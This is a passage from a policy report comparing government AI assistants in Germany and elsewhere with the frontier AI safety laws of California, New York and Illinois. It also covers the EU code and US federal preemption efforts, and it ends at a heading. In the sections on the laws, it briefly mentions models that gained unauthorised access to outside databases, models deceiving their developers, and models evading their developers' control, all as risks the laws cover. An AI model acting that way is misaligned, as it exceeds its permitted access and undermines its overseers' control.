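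When an official asks for a summary of a report, the interface passes the report to a summary service. The service adds instructions on length and tone, sends everything to the model and returns the answer. Many model providers accept requests in the format OpenAI uses, so an administrator can often replace the model by changing an address and a name in the settings, as with Munich's assistant, MUCGPT. After a switch, the agency has to test its standard prompts again, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

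Links to an agency's own documents take more work to replace. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts the documents into passages and stores each one in an index as numbers that represent its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software gives the model the passages that match it best. The agency can keep the index if it changes only the model that writes the answers, but if it changes the model that calculates the numbers, it has to convert every document again because the old and new numbers are not comparable.

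| Part | What a replacement involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | New settings, new tests of prompts | Low |
| Sign-in and permissions | Connecting the staff directory and recreating user groups | Moderate, lower with open standards |
| Links to documents | Reconnecting each source, copying the rules on who may see what | High once many sources are connected |
| Chat histories and saved assistants | Exporting them, if the old product allows it | Varies |
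| Staff habits | New training, rewritten prompts | Moderate |
| Approvals | New data protection and security reviews, talks with staff councils | Slow |

Even changing the model can reopen the approvals if data would go to a different company or country. Bremen's staff councils, for example, have a say in which kinds of data an office may process with its assistant, according to Gesamtpersonalrat Bremen's *Rundschreiben Nr. 10/2025* (2025). KIPITZ, the federal government's platform, was the only one of the seven systems cleared for the lowest level of classified information, so an agency that handles such documents could not simply move to one of the other six.

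### LLMoin spreads through a shared provider

Hamburg began testing its AI assistant, LLMoin, in autumn 2023. *Aktenstaub war gestern* (Jaeger, 2024) describes it as designed to work with any model. About 100 people took part in the pilot (Hamburg Business, *Hamburg's local government testing Large Language Model*, 2024), and regular use started in December 2024. By March 2026 LLMoin had more than 80,000 users in Hamburg, Lower Saxony, Bremen, Rhineland-Palatinate and Saxony-Anhalt (Gierse, *KI-Agenten in der Verwaltung*, 2026), though that figure may include staff who have access but rarely log in.

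Dataport, a public IT provider owned by several Länder, operates LLMoin. All of the five except Rhineland-Palatinate co-own Dataport, and public bodies can usually order from a provider they co-own without a tender. The shared provider may therefore explain LLMoin's spread as well as Hamburg's example does. Municipalities in Schleswig-Holstein can also order LLMoin at a reduced price under a framework contract signed in June 2026, according to Dataport's *KI für Kommunen in Schleswig-Holstein*.

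In Senat Bremen's *Entscheidung über die Einführung LLMoin an allen BASIS.bremen Arbeitsplätzen ab Juli 2025* (2025), officials in the German state proposed the AI assistant LLMoin for about 9,500 workplaces, under a five-year contract that runs until June 2030 and has a planned total cost of roughly €3 million. They rejected ChatGPT, Google AI and Claude because European data protection law restricts sending personal data to countries outside the EU. LLMoin also uses OpenAI's models, but its public provider, Dataport, accesses them through Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe.

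OpenAI and SAP planned to launch a version for the German public sector in 2026 that meets EU legal standards, according to TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI*. That could remove Bremen's main objection, which is legal, while its LLMoin contract still has years to run.

The case for buying rested on little evidence about the assistant itself. Bremen's officials assumed that it would save each employee five minutes a day, or about 100 full-time posts in total. They called this very conservative and cited reports of savings between 20 and 90 minutes, one of them from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The low price still makes the decision easy to defend. Planned running costs for 2026 are €60 per workplace, so at a labour cost of €40 an hour, the assistant pays for itself if it saves each employee an hour and a half a year.

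Bremen's main target for its assistant is that a sixth of users log in on an average day, which doesn't measure time saved. The Land also expects the assistant to make it easier to cut 80 posts a year, as its budget plan requires. Once those posts are gone, it would be harder to give up an assistant, whoever supplies it.

Bremen began using LLMoin in three departments in September 2025 and planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of February 2026, according to Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (2026). The Senate Chancellery gave it a mostly positive rating but complained that its knowledge ended in 2024. Senator für Finanzen Bremen's *LLMoin Nutzende FAQ* lists the model as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Hamburg's regular use began four months before that, so Dataport must have changed the model at least once while the service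 was running. Although the design allows any model, Dataport stayed with the same developer, and GPT-4.1 was almost a year old when Gierse described the service in March 2026.

LLMoin also does little that would make an office depend on it. Users have to upload documents by hand, at most ten at a time, and the assistant cannot send emails or start a workflow. Gierse lists these as shortcomings, and his company sells AI agents that would overcome them. An agent connected to an office's files and procedures would be more useful than LLMoin and much harder to replace.

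### F13 continues without its first developer

Baden-Württemberg presented its assistant, F13, in May 2023. The state had developed the prototype with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up, according to Nemitz's *Integration of artificial intelligence in the administration of Baden-Württemberg* (2023). heise online's *Federal Employment Agency plans to spend 19 million euros on AI* reports that the state administration started using F13 in July 2024 and that Aleph Alpha then offered it to public bodies nationwide.

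Aleph Alpha confirms that it no longer takes part in developing F13, which the state's innovation lab continues as open-source software. The lab published the code in July 2025, and by that October the state was running F13 with models from the French company Mistral. Officials could keep using the assistant after Aleph Alpha, which had helped build it, left the project. This is a clearer case of replacing a supplier than North Rhine-Westphalia's police software so far, because Celonis has yet to run its system for the police.

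The cost of the separation is harder to establish. F13 cost €755,000 to develop in 2024 and €1.212 million in 2025, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 0201 Staatsministerium, Titelgruppe 87 „InnoLab_bw“* (2026). The government did not disclose what its lab paid individual suppliers, citing data protection and confidentiality agreements, so the increase could have come from taking over Aleph Alpha's work or from adding functions.

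The government argues that F13 saves money. It estimates that the most common commercial product would cost €26 a month for each of about 51,500 administrative workplaces, or €1.339 million a month. That is more than F13 cost to develop in all of 2025, but the comparison leaves out the cost of running F13. LLMoin would also be cheaper than the commercial product. At the €5.99 per user that Bremen pays each month, it would cost about €308,000 a month for the same workplaces, or €3.7 million a year.

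F13 has spread more through its components than as a whole product. Hesse's assistant, AIGude, uses some of them, and the Foreign Office's cloud platform hosts a copy of F13. Saarland has an F13 pilot, according to Peter's *F13 in Saarland*, a post on an IT company's blog. Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg, reuses Munich's MUCGPT instead.

| Assistant | Start | Models | Used elsewhere |
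|---|---|---|---|
| LLMoin (Hamburg) | Pilot 2023, regular use December 2024 | OpenAI, through Microsoft's cloud | Four other Länder, some municipalities |
| F13 (Baden-Württemberg) | July 2024 | Operator's choice; Mistral in Baden-Württemberg | Saarland (pilot), Foreign Office platform |
| KIPITZ (federation) | In use by October 2025 | About 50 | Federal agencies |
| NRW.Genius (North Rhine-Westphalia) | Being extended across the state administration in October 2025 | Own servers and cloud | No |
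| AIGude (Hesse) | Pilot by October 2025 | One Mistral model on the state's own servers | No |
| MUCGPT (Munich) | February 2023 | Operator's choice; OpenAI and Mistral in Munich | Stuttgart |

KIPITZ and NRW.Genius have gone furthest in using models side by side. NRW.Genius sends requests with sensitive data to models on the state's own servers and can send requests with harmless data to Microsoft's cloud. Agencies that use KIPITZ choose their models and pay for the hardware, which the federal IT centre then runs for them. They can't recover that money if they leave, but the same machines can run another open model.

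A locally hosted model can be out of date. AIGude's only model, Mixtral 8x7B, was almost two years old when Tiemann and Wachsmann finished collecting their data in October 2025.

### The IT Planning Council and the platform that came too late

A German state that wants to share its assistant can run it for others, as Hamburg and Dataport do, or publish the software, as Baden-Württemberg does. The federal interior ministry keeps a register of AI applications, and a team of the IT Planning Council (IT-Planungsrat) prepares it for reuse across governments. The Council's *Hinweise zur Nachnutzung von LLMoin* refers other governments to Hamburg's documents on data protection, rollout and training, but warns that they fit Hamburg's legal and organisational situation.

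A more formal route is the "one for all" principle, which the Länder already use for online public services. One Land operates a service for the others under common minimum requirements for design, security and support. Tiemann and Wachsmann found that this route had rarely been used for assistants, because the requirements complicate development and raise new legal questions. The Council can also adopt binding standards for data exchange and IT security if the federation and a large majority of the Länder agree.

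In late 2024 IT-Planungsrat (2024) went further and recommended creating, in the medium to long term, a shared platform where all levels of government would develop, buy and use generative AI. Little more than a year later, Tiemann and Wachsmann judged a single platform unrealistic for the time being, partly because many of the separate projects were already well advanced and in use.

This is fairly direct evidence that early adoption by the Länder left national bodies with fewer options, even though it produced no national standard. It matches the worked example in which a better national rule stops being worthwhile before any one system has become the standard. The Länder also developed systems in parallel for two reasons that had little to do with who went first. AI was changing too fast to avoid parallel work, and administrations had different needs. Tiemann and Wachsmann don't consider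 the parallel development a clear disadvantage.

They recommend common interfaces instead, so that a component built for one assistant also works in another. This seems achievable, since all seven systems use the same open-source software, Keycloak, for sign-in and permissions, and most offer similar functions. If the Council made these interfaces a binding standard, the Länder could exchange components while keeping their own assistants and choosing their own suppliers.

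Replacing an assistant would also cause little disruption at present. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Digital sovereignty and large language models in federal administration* concludes that a failure of the language models would not stop the government from working, because staff use them mainly as an aid. This could change as agencies connect assistants to the software they use to process applications, which is a stated purpose of NRW.Genius.

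### School chatbots in Germany and Australia

Schools need chatbots that let teachers control what pupils can do, a requirement that offices don't have. In telli, the German Länder's shared school chatbot, a teacher can set up a learning scenario and open it to a class. Telli gives access to several language models on European servers. Bremen introduced it in summer 2025 and was paying about €100 a month for the text the models processed, which suggests light use. The DigitalPakt Schule, a programme through which the federal government helps the Länder pay for school technology, funded telli's development and introduction. The Länder developed telli together, so its spread is not evidence that they copied one another.

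In Australia, the states built separate products. South Australia began testing EdChat in eight public high schools in 2023, working with Microsoft and using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The New South Wales education department developed NSWEduChat itself and started with 16 schools in early 2024. The department opened it to all public school students from Year 5 in October 2025. South Australia's earlier trial may have reassured other departments that a supervised chatbot was feasible, but EdChat did not become the common product. The states did have common guidance, because education ministers agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools in late 2023.

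The federal government did not adopt either state's chatbot for its own staff. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with more than 7,000 public servants in the first half of 2024, and in November 2025 it announced plans for its own assistant, GovAI Chat. It was already a large Microsoft customer, which probably mattered more than the states' choices for their schools.

### American contracts and shared purchasing

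American states have bought from several developers. Pennsylvania began a pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise in January 2024 that eventually included 175 employees in 14 agencies. They estimated saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it. This is far above Bremen's five minutes, but people can overestimate the time they save, and staff in a pilot may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues. Colorado, which already used Google's office software, tested Google's Gemini with about 150 employees in 2024. New Jersey gave state staff access to an assistant with its own interface in July 2024. Maryland announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2025.

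The largest early purchase for education came from California State University, which announced in February 2025 that it would give ChatGPT Edu to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The 18-month contract cost about $17 million, or roughly $1.80 per person a month. A supplier can afford such a price if it expects students to keep using the product after they graduate. Because the contract is short, the university can reconsider much sooner than Bremen can, but by then courses and assignments may rely on ChatGPT.

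States can also buy through NASPO, the association of state procurement officials. One state leads a competition and negotiates master agreements with several companies. Other states can join an agreement by signing an addendum, in which they can add their own terms, and their agencies can then order. For software, the contract holder is often a reseller that offers many developers' products. Such an agreement can make several competing assistants equally easy to buy, so it helps to spread assistants in general more than any one supplier, unlike Bavaria's police contract, which made one supplier easy to order from. It also makes purchases harder to trace, because the order may name only the reseller.

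A government's existing office software may narrow its choice of AI assistant more than a purchasing agreement does. Microsoft's Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and can search any file the user is allowed to open. This spares the customer most of the work of connecting documents and permissions, but those connections don't transfer to another company's assistant. Microsoft added Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's in September 2025, so the models behind Copilot can change while the customer stays tied to Microsoft.

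Governments can reduce the risk of relying on one AI assistant by using two. Lower Saxony was already using LLMoin when it planned to add Copilot, according to Behörden Spiegel (2025). Using two costs more, but staff who know both can switch if one becomes too expensive or a new law bans it.

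## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

State governments that bought AI assistants chose different products, but California, New York and Illinois used almost the same wording in their laws on frontier AI developers. Such similarity is rare among AI bills, so these laws are a good test of whether one state's rule can become the national rule before Congress acts.

### SB 1047 fails and SB 53 passes

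California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million, as well as some cheaper adaptations of existing models. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. It went much further than the EU's AI Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026.

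Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It takes no position on particular bills and recommends "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage the risks of their models and others check what they disclose.

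Wiener rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around this advice. A California State Assembly committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the scope.

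Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer has four recurring tasks:

1. It publishes a safety framework, follows it and reviews it every year. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company has 30 days to publish any material change and its reasons.
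2. When it releases a new model, it publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.
4. It reports a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in immediate danger, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

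Compute and revenue determine which of these tasks a company has. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for further training. The law counts the total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the company is a frontier developer. If its yearly revenue is $400 million, it has to publish a basic report on the model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If its revenue is above $500 million, it has all four tasks.

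### New York and Illinois follow

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

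A New York governor can sign a bill in return for the legislature passing a second bill with agreed changes. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's text or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that took most of its text from California and kept a few of New York's provisions. They dropped the ban on risky releases and the rules on distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and cut the fines by 90%.

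Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). New York repealed the 2025 text before any company had to comply with it, much as Colorado did with its AI Act.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by a large majority in the spring of 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes it as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of those states requires.

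### The three laws clause by clause

| Clause | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
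| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten, described "in detail" | Same ten |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblowers | Protection, anonymous internal channel, court remedies | No provision | Protection, anonymous internal channel |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
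| Registration | No | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a share of the state's costs |

The entries come from the California statute, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Two summaries of these laws need correcting. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the bill sets 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous reporting channel as an improvement on California's law, but California already requires one. Unlike the Illinois law, California's also lets an employee ask a court for an injunction and recover attorney's fees.

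The three acts are most alike in their definitions. A company that qualifies as a large frontier developer in one state also qualifies in the other two. In all three acts, catastrophic risk comes from a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

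Each state's law imposed stricter duties than the one before, except that New York's has no whistleblower clause. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, tripled the penalty for repeated violations and charged developers for the cost of supervision. Illinois kept all of these changes and added audits. By contrast, most states that passed privacy laws after California chose Virginia's weaker model. Frontier AI laws may have grown stricter partly because they burden only a handful of companies, so each state has fewer opponents to satisfy.

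A developer applies one set of procedures to each model, so the strictest state's rules tend to determine what it does everywhere. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, a company will have three days to report a serious incident there. California allows 15 days, but the extra time will matter little because the company will already have written a report for New York. An audit for Illinois will likewise check a company's compliance with the framework it uses nationwide, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

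All three states also adopted the same gaps. The penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under these acts but face no fines under them. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, mentions models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer would have to report such a break-in only if it caused harm on a catastrophic scale, caused death or injury through loss of control, or involved the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

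### How the texts came to match

New York's legislation shows clear signs of copying from California's, even in its reasons for acting. In one 22-word sentence on why developers should have to disclose information, New York changed only three words. The two versions are at least 86% similar by the method that Pham and colleagues used on AI bills, which counts 80% or more as a match.

Small drafting errors are better evidence that states copied from each other than similar reasoning is. New York's act exempts summaries about the internal use of models from public records requests, but it cites section 1421 as the source of the duty to file them, when that duty is in section 1422. California's act puts the duty in the section that corresponds to New York's 1421, so New York's drafters probably moved the clause and forgot to update the reference. Illinois copied from New York. The New York and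 Illinois acts both penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but neither defines that term.

Together with the reports of Hochul's threat, this is strong evidence for the second part of the claim, that later states make the same choice because the first one did. New York's legislature had written its own text but gave up most of it after California acted. CSIS suggests that SB 53 produced a "lock-in effect", in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards California's milder version once it was enacted. The term fits only loosely, because the evidence shows that SB 53 became the obvious compromise, not that states would now find it hard to abandon.

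California's law takes its threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Both the threshold and the definition that an earlier GovAI Coalition template took from the order have outlived it. Many people worked on several of the texts. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, co-wrote the California report and was a vice chair of a working group on the EU's code for general-purpose AI. CSIS concludes that the frameworks evolved together, with largely the same companies, academics and advocacy groups taking part. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature.

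The largest developers were also publishing safety frameworks before any state required them to. California's legislature states in the act that major developers had already made this an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to withhold models whose risks were unacceptable. The states may have agreed so easily because each was writing into law what the best-known companies already did. If so, California's influence lies mainly in the wording, the thresholds and the decision to make the practice compulsory.

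### Companies, lobbying and reverse federalism

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework while states were debating their bills. It recommended requiring only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. Of the nine approaches CSIS compares, this proposal and the Seoul commitments are the lightest, and only Anthropic's has no security measures against theft or misuse of a model. SB 53 includes such measures and a duty to report incidents, so California did not simply adopt the company's proposal. Both focus on disclosure, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the law, because the governor's experts also recommended disclosure.

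Critics see industry pressure mainly in what the laws leave out. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) contends that negotiators "quietly stripped" an audit requirement from New York's act after months of heavy industry influence. According to MultiState, however, the audit and whistleblower clauses were removed in an earlier amendment, before Hochul's bargain with the sponsor. Bores said the whistleblower clause was dropped because New York labour law already covered most of what it protected. The earlier date does not refute the critics, since companies can lobby a legislature as well as a governor, but it does mean that aligning the act with California's text did not remove the audits.

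The critics' case is stronger for the ban on releasing dangerous models, which the legislature had passed and the governor's deal removed. Similarly, Wiener amended California's bill in July 2025 to require audits by outside evaluators, but the requirement was gone from the final text that September.

Industry opposition did not stop Illinois from adopting SB 315. Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop these, and that the audit is modest because it checks only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois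 Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes OpenAI's endorsement as a sudden reversal.

OpenAI has since turned its support into a general strategy. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, says he would prefer a national framework. Without one, he wants states to pass laws "that mirror one another" and so gradually build a de facto national standard, an approach he calls reverse federalism. He thinks a state law needs three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

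Lehane also warns against "policy creep" beyond these elements and argues that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. According to his summary of OpenAI's frontier safety blueprint, the federal government would test the most advanced models. Developers would have to undergo independent audits, report incidents, maintain strong security and protect whistleblowers, and federal and state efforts would reinforce each other.

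Companies have familiar reasons for wanting matching state laws, which also bind their competitors, as in the California effect. A fixed list of elements also makes it harder for a fourth state to go further, which is part of what companies would otherwise seek from a federal ceiling. But OpenAI's list asks for more than most of the existing laws because it includes audits, which California and New York do not require. The company's support does not prove that the laws are too weak, since a careful company may find a sensible law cheap to obey.

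Lehane expects the size of the three states to make it easier for Congress to build on their approach. He describes this fourth link of the claim as a goal, which is a reason to expect lobbying for it but not evidence that it will happen.

Support for mandated transparency extends beyond the companies. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favours light regulation, published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls it "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. NYU Stern accepts disclosure as a beginning but wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

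### The EU's code of practice

Developers that sell in Europe must also follow the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which explains how to meet these duties.

| Subject | The three states | EU act and code |
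|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European AI Office |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Also large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights |
| Incident deadline | 15 days or 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | From 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for other serious harm |
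| Outside evaluation | Yearly audit of compliance in Illinois only | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions |

The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. All of these fall under the EU's strictest tier, but only the three exceed the American threshold. These counts are estimates and may miss recent models whose developers publish little about training. In *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the consulting firm KPMG expects the number of covered companies and models to grow quickly by 2030.

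The EU code and the Illinois act also differ in what outsiders assess. Under the code, an outside evaluator tests how dangerous the model is, though a company may skip this if the model resembles one already considered safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. In Illinois, the auditor examines whether the company followed its framework, where it departed from it, and how good its internal controls are. A company could pass the Illinois audit with a dangerous model and a weak framework that it follows fully.

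Both the EU and these states expect a company to publish or document a safety framework, assess risks and apply safeguards. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' public frameworks with the EU code and found that they largely agreed. If a developer would have adopted the same procedures for Europe anyway, the state laws explain less of what it does in Texas or Florida. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model, pointing to parallel work on both sides. Still, European requirements may keep a company's procedures uniform even if an American state repealed its law.

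### Michigan, Massachusetts and other bills

In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment compared the bills of California, New York and Michigan and concluded from their differences that the debate over AI governance was not settled. Within a year California's and New York's had converged, but Michigan's had not. House Bill 4668, by the Republican representative Sarah Lightner, covers developers that have spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all their models in the previous twelve months. This would include companies with cheap but powerful models. The bill requires outside audits, as Illinois does, but lets each developer decide whether and how to report incidents. It was far from passing when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026.

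Massachusetts's bill, S. 2630, follows California closely. It has the same revenue and casualty thresholds, the same 15-day deadline and no compulsory audit, and it too was still pending in June. If it passes unchanged, four states will share one set of definitions, but two will have California's lighter duties and two will have stricter ones. Michigan's bill will be the better test of reverse federalism, because its sponsor would have to give up a different approach, and a bargain with a Democratic governor couldn't explain the change.

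States also combine frontier safety with other subjects. In Illinois, Didech's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have combined safety plans and audits for frontier developers with child protection duties for large chatbot providers. The legislature chose the narrower SB 315. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required developers to publish documentation about their training data. A developer that follows only the common template would therefore still miss duties in its home state.

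### What developers have done

The three acts allow a company to comply with one document. They cover the same ten topics, and the transparency report can be part of the system card, the technical description that developers already publish with a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with European data protection law. Both base their conclusions on companies' incentives, which are strong, but offer little evidence of what companies have changed.

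Anthropic has come close to using one compliance document. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework intended for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This lets the company revise its voluntary promises without changing the text that California can fine it for breaking.

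A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. NYU Stern found in July 2026 that several companies still made commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could meaningfully check. This is only one example, and vague promises were common before the law, but it suggests that SB 53 had not made the frameworks precise in its first six months.

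Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Before 2026 an outsider could only have criticised the company for breaking a promise, but such an accusation can now lead to a fine, although only California's attorney general can bring the case.

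In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave it to selected organisations because it could find software vulnerabilities. This was the best-known AI safety decision of the year, and CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it. New York's original act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they judged its risk unreasonable, but the common template omits that clause. A national standard built on the three laws would therefore leave such decisions to the companies.

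For a broader answer, researchers need measurements from before and after the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for 2025 found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 34%. If both groups repeated their assessments with the same criteria, they could show whether disclosure or testing had improved, but not whether California's law, EU rules or the models' growing abilities had caused the improvement. Studying a company that operates only in the United States would help separate California's influence from the EU's, but few frontier developers do.

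### How easily the template could change

Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. They also expect early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks have to be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape California's approach for years. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they have some stake in how the law works.

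The acts make some of these choices easy to revise. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it should align them with federal ones where that serves the law's purpose. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the states' rules could diverge without new legislation. Companies must already review their frameworks every year, so a change in the required contents would add little work.

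The agencies that administer these laws may outlast the laws' current wording. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administration, so their agencies' income does not depend entirely on yearly budget decisions. Pierson's argument about institutions suggests that such agencies will make the laws harder to abandon. This is still a prediction, because neither state's law has taken effect.

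All three acts also leave room for a federal rule. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, though New York also requires copies of the reports. In Illinois, a federal standard can substitute for the whole act, but only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own, which fits Cooley's description of the audit as the law's distinguishing feature. A weaker federal standard would therefore replace little of the Illinois law unless Congress expressly preempted it.

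The first official evidence on how the laws work will be yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report. California has to publish them from January 2027, without naming the developers. New York follows in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

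## The federal response in the United States

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all leave room for a federal standard, but Congress has not passed one. In 2025 Republican leaders and the White House tried to stop states from regulating AI and offered no safety rules in exchange. Since June 2026 members of both parties have drafted federal rules for frontier developers, and much of the text resembles the three state laws.

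### The moratorium and the second attempt

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

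To win votes in the Senate, supporters shortened the ban to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had negotiated that compromise, then rejected it because it could still block laws protecting children and artists. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

State laws probably did limit Congress, since some of them already had defenders who would have lost something. But the margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who led the push for it, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The moratorium also would not have replaced the state laws with anything, so the vote is weaker evidence about a federal law that replaces them with similar rules.

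Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, through the annual defence bill. President Trump supported them, arguing that China would catch up unless the United States had one federal standard. The leaders gave up within weeks. Senate majority leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and suggested that a compromise might preserve some state powers, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a reposted news report.

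### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

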